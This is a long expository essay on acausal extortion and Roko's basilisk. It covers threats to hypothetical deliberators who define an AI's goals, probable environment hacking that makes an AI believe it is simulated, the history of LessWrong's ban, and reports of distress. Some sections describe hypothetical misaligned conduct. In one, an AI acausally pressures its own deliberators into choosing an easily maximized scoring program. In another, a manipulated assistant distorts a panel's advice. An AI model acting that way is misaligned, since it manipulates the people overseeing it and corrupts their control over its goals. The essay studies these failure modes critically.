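One commenter, whose variant of indirect normativity replaces the single person with a team of emulated researchers, defended the approach. He argued that everything depends on how the researchers think such issues through. They could notice any problem that people can notice now, and they could avoid bargaining with anybody while they had only human abilities or relied on tools they poorly understood. He concluded that a designer should worry only about problems that nobody could solve. He also doubted that blackmail was distinct from bargaining. In his view, someone who suffers from blackmail may just be bad at bargaining, and should get good at it before facing strong opponents.

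He is probably right that the researchers would notice the problem. A few forum users found it without any special resources, so a team with centuries to think surely would too. It is less clear that they could stay out of the bargain. A trade negotiator who isn't ready can stay at home and make the other side wait, but X's threat applies to anyone who fails to comply, including people who have declined to bargain. Declining protects the researchers only if X expects it, so it amounts to a policy of refusing to comply.

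The researchers would also have to notice the danger before they had studied X in much depth, and then resist it for as long as the deliberation lasted. If they failed, no outsider could step in and tell the frightened team to take a break, because the deliberation exists only as a definition. The designers settle how the team would behave under pressure when they choose whom to model and in what environment.

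Early discussion of the proposal raised a simpler worry, that the person deliberating might not be capable of the task Christiano set. A village fool would fail, and it isn't obvious that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. The person must also resist extortion, and choosing someone cleverer might not ensure that, since a cleverer person could also model X better.

### Making the AI doubt where it is

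Probable environment hacking can steer the AI by changing its beliefs about its surroundings, without influencing the deliberators. Yudkowsky expected the attack to succeed by default if three conditions held.

The AI has to reason about what causes its sense data. One approach is naturalized induction, in which an AI treats itself as part of the world it is trying to explain. It tries to predict what its camera will show next and to work out what is producing the picture, which might be a laboratory or a superintelligence's computer.

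It must also think that distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe. Such a superintelligence could spend modest resources on simulating copies of the AI and gain control of everything the AI would ever have reached. The AI works this out and raises its estimate of the chance that it is a copy. Suppose there are a million copies and one original, and the AI can't tell which it is. If it considers each equally likely, it puts the chance that it is a copy at 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999%.

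The AI's goals also have to depend on what it believes about its environment. Yudkowsky's example is a "do what I mean" design, in which the AI identifies its programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, models them and does what they really want. If the AI decides that it is in a simulation, it will conclude that the keystrokes come from something the simulator put there, with wishes the simulator chose. It will still be trying to serve its programmers, but it will be mistaken about who they are.

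This last condition can apply even to Christiano's 2012 AI, whose goal is a mathematical definition with the same value inside a simulation as outside one. The AI can only estimate that value, and Christiano hoped, among other things, that it could learn by watching people. An early commenter on the proposal considered an AI that assumes its environment is a random draw from all computable environments. Such an AI in effect assumes that it lives in a simulation, and since the simulator might have perverse motives, what the AI sees should perhaps lead it to very different conclusions. X could then distort the AI's estimate without changing the definition. The commenter expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid the problem, but did not show how.

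X might be able to interfere with the definition as well. Christiano (2011) raised this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications* for definitions that pick out a person by simplicity, such as the shortest program that reproduces a record of the person's behaviour. That program might describe a universe in which a far more powerful agent is simulating the person. The definition would then pick out the simulated person, and the agent could control what they say by altering their simulated surroundings. The person might never realize it.

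### Can an AI learn that it is not in a simulation?

In the comments under Yudkowsky's page, Christiano argued that the danger depends on how sure the AI is. In what he called the weak regime, the AI's beliefs about simulations cause only a small number of errors, and people can limit the total damage by correcting them. He still considered this a very hard constraint on designers. The errors could occur in all of the AI's prediction systems at once and last until a human intervened, so designers would have to ensure that no small number of errors could be disastrous. He added that many less exotic problems impose a similar constraint.

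In the strong regime, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire but called it a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it would turn out to be in a simulation should have learned that it isn't in one.

A made-up example shows how quickly the AI might learn. Suppose it is weighing two hypotheses. One is that it is in a simulation and there is a 99.9% chance that the simulator will visibly interfere at the next step. The other is that it is in the real world and there is a 99.9% chance that the next step will be ordinary. The AI starts out 99.999% sure of the simulation hypothesis, which is odds of about 100,000 to 1. Each ordinary step divides those odds by 999, so they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the simulation after one step and about 10 to 1 against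 it after two.

Learning from experience protects the AI only because the simulator is assumed to interfere at every step. A patient simulator would do nothing until the AI faced a decision that mattered. Until then the two hypotheses predict the same things, so the AI can't learn which is true. Experience may therefore correct thousands of small errors without preventing a large one when that decision comes.

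Yudkowsky questioned whether the AI would be making an error. If it correctly forecasts that distant superintelligences are creating millions of simulations of it, its belief that it is probably simulated might be true. He thought that simulating an AI from before an intelligence explosion would take them very few resources. A correction process that removes only false beliefs would then fail. In the example with a million copies, if every AI concludes that it is a copy, the only one that is wrong is the original, which is also the only one in a position to give away the Earth.

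Christiano replied that the mistake was to assume that one is equally likely to be any such observer. He considered that assumption itself a critical failure of learning, and thought that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" presupposed too much philosophy. He gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal AI with unlimited computing power, which competes with every possible predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. People could argue about whether AIXI would put the chance of being in a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but they should agree that it would not reach a figure with more than twenty nines after the decimal point. He thought existing techniques probably wouldn't produce that much confidence either.

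Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly worried about different things. Christiano asked whether a well-designed learner would hold the belief, and Yudkowsky asked whether people would be safe from an AI that held it for good reasons. The answer to Yudkowsky's question depends a lot on the AI's goals. An AI that cares only about the real world, like the one in the thread on Nelson's scheme that wanted only real paperclips, can believe that it is almost certainly a copy and still act as if it were the original. An AI that cares about simulated people, or that wants to please whoever is at the keyboard, can't ignore that possibility as easily.

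The AI or its deliberators might try to find out who would be simulating them. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field for this called metacosmology. Researchers would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, and what the minds there would want and what resources they would have, then use this to work out how probable different simulations are. Kosoy thinks this research could have practical benefits but could also produce hazardous knowledge, so the researchers would need to commit beforehand to refusing blackmail. Investigating probable environment hacking would thus expose the deliberators to ordinary acausal threats, even if they began only to protect the AI.

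### When the AI steers its own deliberators

Wei Dai suggested that the AI itself might interfere with the deliberation. The AI in Christiano's proposal tries to raise a number that it can't physically affect, since the deliberation that produces the number never takes place. It can influence the number only because the definition somehow refers to what the AI does, as the scoring program did in the earlier illustration, so the proposal relies on the AI having a kind of acausal control. Dai worried that this control might extend to the hypothetical person, and that the AI would use it to make the person output something easy to maximize.

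Suppose, again for illustration, that the person is choosing between two scoring programs. One measures how well humanity flourishes, and the AI expects to score 60 out of 100 on it. The other returns 100 whatever happens. An AI that only maximizes its score would prefer the second. It can't argue for that choice, because nothing it says will reach the person. But the person may try to predict what the AI would do under each program. If the AI uses a logical decision theory, it might gain by being disposed to do something terrible under the first program, so that the person avoids choosing it, and the deliberators' own AI would then be the extorter. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not try this, because it would treat the person's choice as fixed.

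On further thought, Dai considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, regardless of what kind of thing the person outputs.

Another participant answered that the AI can't control people who don't listen to it. He called this a reverse AI box problem, because the simulated people have to keep the AI out, whereas the usual problem is to keep an AI inside a sealed computer. Their program should take no input and not run a copy of the outer AI, for the same reason that it shouldn't run any other dangerous AI. The outer AI would still control the score, as intended, but not the people deciding how to score it.

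Dai suspected that Christiano instead saw this separation as a safety rule that the simulated people might relax or discard once they had enough power and theoretical understanding to do so safely. They would have a sensible reason to, because before settling on a scoring program they would want to know what the AI would do with it. To find out, they might partly simulate the AI or try to reason about its behaviour. The other participant accepted the point.

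This also weakens the earlier assurance that capable deliberators would avoid the hazard, because capable people check the consequences of a decision before making it, and here that means modelling the AI.

### A panel and a hypothetical person compared

A threat could reach either a physical panel or a hypothetical person, but the hypothetical person looks like the easier target. If X can work out how the person is defined, it only has to run that definition, whereas predicting a panel would mean modeling several people, their AI assistants and the world they live in. The hypothetical person also has more computing power to study X with. A panel can adjourn or ask for advice, and other people may be able to overrule it.

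Probable environment hacking is mainly a danger to AIs. Elga's Dr. Evil argument applies to people, and X could in principle simulate panel members, but X would have to reproduce their lives well enough that they couldn't tell the difference. Their AI assistants would probably be much easier to copy. An assistant that believed it was in a simulation might give the panel distorted advice, even if nobody on the panel had ever thought about X. A panel that checks the advice and can reverse its decisions is in Christiano's weak regime. It loses that advantage if it makes an irreversible decision based on one unchecked answer.

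Interference with the formal definition of a person can't affect a physical panel, because nobody needs a formula to find its members. Dai's worry also matters less for a physical panel. An AI that consults one can already influence it by choosing which evidence to present, so acausal influence would add little. But the AI might save time by predicting the panel's answers instead of asking for them. For those questions, the deliberation is hypothetical and has the same weaknesses as any other of that kind.

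Christiano later proposed an intermediate version. It defines the AI's goal through the answers of people who live in the real world under the AI's protection and who can delegate to people in their future. The AI still has to predict many of these answers. Ideally, the people in its predictions would be indistinguishable from real ones, so nobody would conclude from their surroundings that they were responsible for working out the AI's goal. They would then lack the knowledge that the reconstructed argument starts from.

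Dai asked how the AI could get such people's opinion on what somebody else should do, when they would be absorbed in their own lives. It could copy one of them and explain the situation to the copy, but the copy would then know that it wasn't living in the real world. Christiano answered that the AI could ask people only what they wanted for their own future. He conceded that a strong form of this probably wouldn't work. People might grow wiser, realize that something in their past had gone badly wrong, and keep quiet about it because the AI would respond by choosing a different future, in which they would never exist.

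## How strong are the reasons to doubt that such extortion works?

All of these attacks assume that X has something to gain by threatening a deliberator. The usual view on LessWrong is that such threats don't work on humans, but its users disagree about why. In 2026 one user asked for a single, reasonably clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion that would hold however deeply a person had already thought about it. The replies gave half a dozen reasons, and that user found none of them decisive.

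### Can anyone model X well enough?

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raymond Arnold argues mainly that human minds can imagine a future AI only vaguely. He would want at least a planet-sized brain, and a long study of rationality and moral philosophy, before he tried to simulate an AI that might blackmail him. By then, he thinks, he would probably also know how to trade with aliens that don't extort anyone. In a 2014 statement that Arnold quotes, Yudkowsky doubted that even someone trying to get blackmailed this way could manage it.

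Detail matters because X would rather bluff than punish. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes the same problem with a promise in place of a threat. Suppose people release an AI that promises to spend half the universe on things they value, because they estimate that the promise is worth a quarter of the universe in expectation. Many treacherous AIs look exactly like the honest one, so people who reason this way would release them all. An AI that breaks the promise is just as likely to be released and gets twice as many paperclips. The panel has the same problem if it can't tell an X that punishes from one that doesn't.

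A participant in the 2026 thread recalled someone asking whether a superintelligence could push the chance of punishing a particular person below about one in 10^24. Soares had answered, "Flatly: yes." The participant explained that the AI would know the person had no way to tell.

The person who started the thread later wrote a longer defence of the view that extortion might work on humans. They argued that nobody has to model a whole superintelligence, only the part that decides whether to punish. If a short argument settles that decision, a human can follow the argument too.

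This is a fair reply to the demand for a planet-sized brain, since people can predict that a shop will open tomorrow without simulating the shopkeeper. But they have seen shops open before, and nobody has seen a superintelligence settle this question. X could understand the argument, notice that humans find it convincing, and still not punish anyone. The defence's answer is that if X follows a logical decision theory and can set the argument aside, then a human who accepted it must have made a mistake. That may be so, but the human has no way to find out whether X would set it aside.

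### An extorter who is easier to model

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question by a newcomer to LessWrong, tries to avoid the problem by making the extorter weaker. An alien that is not itself superintelligent controls a superintelligent AI. The alien has the AI simulate other branches of the multiverse, and in one of them it notices a person who has thought of this possibility. It decides to have the AI create and torture an enormous number of copies of the person unless they take a certain action. The person can't tell whether they are a copy, so they seem to have a reason to obey, and they have had to model only the alien, not the AI.

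One objection is that the scenario is absurdly unlikely. The post replies by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, claiming that it implies every possible outcome occurs in some branch. If so, the alien is certain to exist somewhere. But that doesn't determine how much weight the person should give the alien's branch. Other branches would contain aliens that torture people for obeying, and those aliens could run just as many simulations.

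It also considers the person who resolves to ignore all blackmail. Humans can't commit themselves with certainty, it argues, so some copies will give in, and the alien can expect to gain at least a little. In the earlier model a small chance of compliance isn't enough, because the gain also has to cover the cost of punishing everyone else. The alien's threat is frightening because of the number of copies and the length of the torture, and both make it more expensive to carry out. With *G* at 100 and *k* at 1, raising *C* from 10 to 1,000 raises the compliance probability the alien needs from 0.1 to 0.91. (A bluff would still be cheap, which is a reason for the person to expect one.)

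The alien is also harder to model than it first appears. To predict its reaction, the person has to know both what it is thinking and what it sees, which is the output of a superintelligence's simulation. The person might understand its motives in a general way, but that is far from enough to know that it would follow through.

The scenario does show that human limits are a weaker defence than they seem, because Arnold's argument is about modelling a superintelligence, and an extorter need not be one.

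### Unknown demands

X can't gain from a threat unless the panel knows what X wants. One participant in the 2026 thread argued that people have no idea what extorters would want. An AI might punish people who failed to help create it, but a rival AI might punish those who did help. Extorters would probably want something stranger that nobody has thought of.

The person who started the thread replied that nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. Similarly, people might guess that a superintelligence would want to exist, even if they know little else about it. The other participant answered that people have a good theory of chess and long experience with it, but have neither for acausal bargaining.

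The guess has some force for an AI like Roko's, which might also have records of what its targets did, but X exists whatever the panel decides. The panel can guess that X wants resources, since most goals are easier to reach with more of them. But it still has to work out what X would want done with the galaxies, and it can't act on knowing only that X would use them differently from humans.

### Do opposite threats cancel?

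Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish that belief. Several people in the thread applied this reply to extortion, arguing that for every X that would punish the panel for keeping the galaxies, there might be a Y that would punish it for giving them up.

*Is acausal extortion possible?* objects that if this is right, the person gets tortured whatever they do. But that would give them no reason to prefer one action to another. A better objection is that the threats have to cancel almost exactly. Take the earlier values of 100 for keeping the galaxies and 20 for giving them up, and suppose that X and Y each threaten a harm of 1,000,000. If the panel thinks the chance that X would punish it for keeping them is 0.0011, and the chance that Y would punish it for giving them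 up is 0.0010, the expected harms are 1,100 and 1,000. The difference of 100 is more than the 80 that the panel would lose by giving up the galaxies. So a gap of 0.01 percentage points between the two chances decides the matter, and nobody could estimate them that precisely.

Conflict between extorters is a stronger defence when considered from X's side. If the panel can meet only one of several incompatible demands, the probabilities that it meets each one can't add up to more than 1. In the earlier model, with *G* at 100, a threat is worthwhile only if the probability of compliance is above 0.1, so at most nine such extorters could gain by threatening the same panel. With *G* at 10,000, about 900 could. The defence therefore weakens as the prize grows, but it doesn't depend on the panel being ignorant or on threats balancing.

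Extorters could get around this problem by making one joint demand and dividing the proceeds. According to the longer defence of the basilisk, this is likely because agents able to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate, and would gain more by it. The participant who had raised the issue of unknown demands doubted that extorters would be natural allies. AIs that lack human values are probably as different from each other as they are from humans, and some have directly opposed goals. Galaxies are easy to divide, which makes a bargain easier to imagine. But the extorters would have to reach it without communicating, and the panel would have to work out what they had agreed.

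### Would an AI choose to be an extorter?

Another participant in the thread questioned why a superintelligence would use a logical decision theory. An AI that starts out with causal decision theory has a reason to change itself into one that keeps its threats and promises, because others may then predict that it will keep them. But by its original standards, the change is worth making only for predictions that the change can cause. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the AI should become an agent that takes one box if Omega will examine it tomorrow, but it should still take both boxes if Omega examined it yesterday.

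This is a serious doubt in the panel's case. Nothing X does can ever cause the panel to predict anything, so if X began as a causal reasoner, it would have no reason to become disposed to punish the panel.

The person who started the thread replied that an AI might already have learned a logical decision theory by the time it became superintelligent. The participant answered that learning about a theory isn't the same as following it. That is true, but builders who think logical decision theories perform better might deliberately build AIs that follow them. The participant's argument is a reason to expect fewer extorters, but it can't rule them out, and nobody knows how many civilizations build each kind of AI.

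### Norms among distant agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch doubts the whole picture of a single extorter and a single victim. He calls his alternative acausal normalcy, and Arnold recommends it to people who can't stop worrying about one particular threat. Critch makes three changes to the usual story:

- Agents would reach agreements by writing arguments or proofs about each other, which takes much less computing than simulations nested inside simulations.
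- An agent would do better to work out what distant agents in general value, and provide that, than to bargain with one of them, since many could then reward it at once.
- Distant agents form something like a society. Each has some influence over what the rest tolerate, and can refuse to trade with those who behave badly.

Whatever is common in such a society becomes an obvious point for everyone to settle on, which makes it more common. Critch thinks humanity has long done a rough version of this reasoning under the name of moral philosophy.

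This might seem to require endless reasoning about reasoning. To show that it need not, Critch points to a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that two civilizations both keep some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose that they will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. The argument then takes six steps:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
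2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). Given step 1, anyone with a proof of *x* can turn it into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption about how the civilizations behave.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Step 4 now has a proof.
6. *x*. This follows from steps 3 and 5.

Neither civilization has to simulate the other. But the lemma doesn't show that any real civilization behaves as step 3 assumes, or that two civilizations with no contact could each know this about the other. It also works for any *x*, so two extorters could use the same six steps to agree on whom to threaten.

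Critch therefore needs a separate argument about which norms would prevail, and he offers suggestions more than proofs. He expects many of them to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a firewall or a national border, and to require consent before anyone crosses one. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems more basic than "copy this season's fashions", he thinks, because it concerns a boundary. On a cosmic scale, he suggests that a distant civilization should get consent before filling humanity's surroundings with copies of itself or its ideas. He also suggests that if someone opens their mind to another agent's influence, that agent should give them true and helpful beliefs, not false or harmful ones. An X that used the panel's model of it to frighten the panel would break this norm.

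Distant agents who could agree on anything would also have reason to rule out extortion in particular, because carrying out a threat is bad for both sides. One participant in the thread thought that a general rule against deliberately producing what others most want to avoid would be easier to agree on than any of the peculiar reasons for breaking it.

Such a norm deters X only if X expects to lose more by breaking it than it gains from extortion. In the earlier model, X expected a net gain of 22 from threatening the panel with no policy, so it would hold back if it expected to lose more than 22 in trade with others. With *G* at 10,000, the expected loss would have to exceed 2,992. The other agents would also have to predict that X extorts, since they can't observe it either.

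Wei Dai asked Critch why distant agents would settle on norms when each could work out its own values and then merge with the others into a single agent pursuing a compromise. Critch replied that merging is risky because an agent might exaggerate its preferences to skew the compromise in its favor, so the others would need some rules about boundaries before they could merge safely. Dai also suspected that most distant agents are AIs that other civilizations built by accident and failed to control. Critch's own view strengthens this worry, since he strongly suspects that AIs built on Earth would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, and it is hard to see why AIs built elsewhere would be more likely to.

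Even if such norms exist, they might not protect humans. The longer defence of the basilisk compares humans to animals, which humans kill and eat while keeping moral rules among themselves. Superintelligences might likewise respect only those who can take part in their bargaining. Critch's supporters could answer that X can't be sure it is among the most capable agents, so it has a reason to prefer a norm that also protects the weak. The strength of that reason depends on what X believes about its rivals, which nobody knows.

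Critch concludes that no powerful information hazards (true ideas that harm those who learn them) in acausal trade survive "clear and circumspect reasoning". The theorems support a narrower claim, that agents of a certain kind can reach agreement with little effort. His conclusion also doesn't cover less careful reasoning, and a panel can do a lot of damage by acting on a mistake.

Critch's view also fits awkwardly with Arnold's. Arnold is reassured by how much computing it takes to simulate an extorter, while Critch thinks distant agents can reach norms through short arguments. If short arguments are enough for norms, they might be enough for threats. A reader who had come to Arnold's post for comfort remarked that this made the subject a bit scarier. But the cases differ, because many unlike agents could find a simple norm independently, whereas a threat requires the target to know what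 one particular kind of agent wants and would do.

### How much do imperfect doubts add up to?

According to the longer defence of the basilisk, the lack of a decisive counterargument is grounds for complying, because even a 0.1% chance is too high if the torture is bad enough. Readers voted the post down. Its argument doesn't account for how doubts combine. If three independent doubts each left a 10% chance that extortion works, together they would leave 0.1%, although none is close to decisive. Someone who would obey any sufficiently horrible threat, however improbable, is also the kind of target an extorter wants.

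Commenting on Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Christiano argued that concerns AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need to meet a higher standard of proof. Otherwise, researchers will get used to crazy-sounding concerns turning out to be crazy, and will dismiss the real ones along with the people who raise them. He was discussing an AI that simulates a hostile superintelligence, but the advice applies at least as well to blackmail.

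Yudkowsky agreed that he would not put this problem high on a list for people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously. He compared this to leaving nanotechnology out of his scenarios even though he considered the physics straightforward. He still disagreed about whether designers should worry about the problem.

Christiano also gave two reasons for not worrying. First, thinking about aliens would be a real problem only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about them became the best way to build a powerful AI. Second, an AI with enough computing power for such speculation would already be thinking about how to think, so the risk would depend on whether it judged its own robustness accurately, which designers have to get right anyway. The first reason doesn't help a panel whose job is to study distant agents, but the second does, because an assistant that knew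 it was easy to manipulate could warn the panel before going further.

### What changes with AI assistance

A casual reader is hard to extort because they can't model the distant agent X, don't know what X wants and have little to offer it. A panel with AI assistants and decades to work may lose all three of these protections.

This was why Dai, commenting on Arnold's post, worried about the time after advanced AI arrives, whether or not that AI shares human values. He added that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence. Arnold hopes that anyone able to model an extorter will also know how to deal with one. Dai's remark suggests that for a time this won't be true, because AI assistants will be able to model distant minds in detail before the philosophy is finished.

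*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes the even more pessimistic claim that distant superintelligences will by default exploit any AI whose designers were not careful enough. If that were true, the panel's assistants could be compromised before the panel had considered any threats. But the claim is true only if X can predict the assistants well and finds the exploitation worthwhile, and the doubts about those conditions apply here too.

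Study also reduces a panel's ignorance of X's demand, which removes some of the reassurance that threats cancel. A panel that knows nothing about X or Y may treat them as equally likely, but after decades of study it may conclude that X is 10% more likely, which was enough to tip the decision in the example above. If extorters do want incompatible things, however, more research will only make this clearer, and each of them will still have to share the panel's possible compliance with the others. A cleverer panel could discover whether distant agents conflict in this way, and how many superintelligences follow a logical decision theory, but it couldn't change either fact.

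Shared norms might protect a capable panel better than an ordinary person. Arnold compares humanity's place among distant agents to that of a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. If the adults' rules cover only those who can understand and keep them, a child has little protection, but a panel that could reason about the rules and make itself predictable to the others might be covered. The panel would also have more to offer in trade, so other agents would have a reason to object if X threatened it. But to find out whether such rules exist, the panel would have to study distant agents, including some that might not follow the rules.

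## Is discussing the argument itself hazardous?

If an extorter's leverage comes from what its target has worked out, explaining acausal extortion to people might expose them to it. Yudkowsky banned the subject from LessWrong partly for this reason. A more ordinary worry is that the argument frightens some readers. But if people never discuss the threat, they can't prepare for it.

Exposure to the argument harms a reader only if extortion can work on them, but anyone who believes it might work can be distressed. Avoiding discussion can also harm people who build an AI or convene a panel without knowing about the problem. This can happen even if no extorter exists, since an AI that wrongly believes in one may still obey its supposed demands.

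### What kind of hazard it would be

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories are relevant to extortion.

The closest is what he called a commitment hazard, in which learning something makes it harder to commit credibly. One of his examples is blackmail. A blackmailer who has embarrassing information about a woman has no power over her until she learns of the threat. Another is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't swerve reliably at the last moment, so a rational opponent has to give way. A panel that has never considered X has a similar advantage, though it didn't choose to be ignorant.

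Bostrom also described a knowing-too-much hazard, in which having information makes someone a target. For example, two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife were later executed after a supposedly unrelated trial. Roko's AI would be an extreme case, because it would single out people for having considered the argument.

Both categories apply only if the threat is real. If it isn't, the argument is false and seems to fall outside Bostrom's definition. But he had another category, ideological hazard, for true information that does harm by combining with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. In his example, Bob obeys everything in a certain scripture but hasn't yet read its instruction to drink sea water. It is true that the scripture contains this instruction, and learning of it could kill him. Similarly, it is true that somebody has argued that a superintelligence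 would punish people who fail to help it. A reader who learns this and also believes in obeying any sufficiently terrible threat, however improbable, could do something harmful. Keeping quiet about the argument's weaknesses would not help this reader. Bostrom noted that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more.

The hazard also depends on how much detail a person has. Bostrom distinguished hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazardous ideas, such as using fission to make a bomb. The idea alone may be enough for someone with the skill to work out the rest. In 2010 Yudkowsky warned people against thinking about blackmailing superintelligences "in sufficient detail", though he wasn't sure he knew the sufficient detail himself. A panel with AI assistants and decades to work is much more like Bostrom's skilled person than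 an ordinary reader is.

An ordinary reader also has little to offer. Suppose that in the earlier model X gains only 1 if the reader complies, but still loses 10 if it punishes and 1 by making the prediction. To break even, X then needs a compliance probability of 11/11, so it gains nothing overall even from a reader who is certain to obey.

Secrecy about extortion also differs from secrecy about pathogens, because it keeps nothing from X, the extorter. X will never see a forum post, and doesn't need to if it can predict the panel, so publishing the argument matters only if it changes what readers are disposed to do. Roko's AI, by contrast, might be able to read what its targets wrote, because it would exist in their future.

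### What Yudkowsky removed, and why

Roko published his post on 23 July 2010. He reported that the idea had given terrible nightmares to one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capitals, then deleted the post and the discussion beneath it and banned the topic from the site.

In the comment, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the ban. He did not want the post to give people nightmares, or to give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against people who had thought about them in enough detail. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about them in this way knew enough to be in danger.

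He later explained himself more fully on Reddit, saying he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had never believed that an AI built on humanity's extrapolated values would torture anybody. He feared that some unknown variant of the argument might survive the obvious objections. He thought no variant could benefit the people who heard it, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the argument was to be right. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the idea might work, had put it on the public internet.

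This differs slightly from what he wrote in 2010, when he said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do evil. The two accounts are compatible, since he already doubted that anybody knew enough to be at risk. But few outsiders could have worked that out from a furious comment and a deleted page.

In 2014 Yudkowsky went further and said that experts should never discuss real information hazards in public, even to explain why one fails, because somebody might see how to fix it. He broke this rule, with some reluctance, to explain what was wrong with Roko's argument. If everyone had followed it, a frightened reader could not have found an expert explanation of why the threat was weak.

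The ban lasted about five years. In October 2015 Rob Bensinger announced a new wiki page about the episode and told users that the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators might still delete poor discussions. The ban had never completely stopped discussion. Users had an "uncensored" thread elsewhere for such topics, and by 2014 they were joking about the basilisk on LessWrong itself.

### How the ban spread the idea

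A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience. According to LessWrong, the editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's users accepted Roko's argument. RationalWiki later published a separate article on the basilisk, which remained the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong's users could not set out their views on their own site. RationalWiki's editors thought that Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, but he had been arguing against it.

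The magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd* brought the basilisk to a much larger audience in 2014. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one user guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had caused a hundred more people to hear of the idea. That estimate must have been far too low by then. Another user thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning the idea from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong for years.

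Bostrom warned in general terms that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

These examples don't show that suppression usually fails, because, as a commenter on Bensinger's announcement pointed out, people hear about censorship only when it fails. By his account, moderators of Reddit's technology forum used a bot to remove every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky had deleted the post quietly and written to Roko in private, the idea might not have spread.

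Bensinger criticized the public row. He thought that if someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko publicly, and that if it was beyond repair, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people how to handle real hazards.

### What secrecy cost

The 2013 LessWrong post against Christiano's proposal ended with a request for Yudkowsky to reconsider, on the grounds that somebody might have found the flaw in the proposal sooner if more users had understood basilisks.

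The comments give this some support. One user said that people had found the flaw earlier but couldn't discuss it on the site. When asked who, he could vouch only for himself, and he wasn't certain he had the same flaw in mind. Another had thought of it while reading the proposal but assumed Christiano already knew. So the ban may explain the first user's silence, but not the second's. The delay did little harm because Christiano had published the proposal only in 2012 and nobody was building the AI, but it would have mattered a great deal to a project about to build one.

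Yudkowsky kept quiet about the blackmail of AIs when he first noticed the problem, but by 2013 his institute was holding workshops on it. Secrecy probably works best this way, with a few informed people developing a defence while everybody else stays ignorant. But it protects only the designers who know whom to ask. Christiano was designing an AI's goal when somebody finally put the argument to him, and he agreed that it was serious.

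The secrecy also made the discussion worse. People communicated in hints and private messages, often without knowing whether they were talking about the same thing. One commenter said that hearing of a dangerous secret made him want to learn it.

Keeping a panel's acausal reasoning secret would also prevent the people who had deferred to it from checking its work. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status and power from what only they are allowed to know. Outsiders therefore have reason to be sceptical when insiders say something is too dangerous to share.

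Bostrom also observed that serious researchers may avoid subjects that attract crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. The ban made acausal extortion more notorious, and so probably made it harder to interest the people best able to find a defence.

### Reports of distress

Most of the evidence that the argument upsets people is anecdotal. The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey did ask respondents whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about Roko's basilisk. Most said no, and the minority who said yes could have meant anything from a passing worry to lasting distress.

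Critch wrote that a few people had told him thinking about acausal trade had been a mental health hazard for people they knew. He came to believe the harm was due more to how people had presented the subject, with too much attention to the worst possible trades, than to anything true about it.

Arnold's evidence is more direct. He helps moderate LessWrong, and he wrote his post because about once a month a new user arrives worried about acausal extortion. When other users explained why there was no need to worry, the newcomer would raise a special case they hadn't covered. Arnold thinks many of these people are in a loop of anxiety that each new explanation keeps going. He suggests sleep, exercise, friends, other interests and, where needed, a therapist or psychiatrist, but admits that he doesn't know what works and has never watched anybody recover. One reader replied that they had been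 thinking about the subject for ten months and recognised the loop in themselves.

Arnold also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not troubled by it. Moderators mostly hear from people who are worried, and Arnold's friends aren't typical, so combining the two groups doesn't show how common such worry is.

Some reports of harm were exaggerated as they were repeated. Wikipedia once claimed that Yudkowsky had said the idea caused nervous breakdowns among readers. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the sources and found that none supported this. One source repeated a rumour about a single reader, and the whole story seemed to come from Roko's remark about one person's nightmares.

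Distress among a panel's members would matter beyond their own welfare, because frightened people may be more willing to comply with a threat, real or imagined.

### Is it better not to think about it?

Arnold argues that readers anxious about acausal trade should think about something else, whether or not it is risky. If it is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time.

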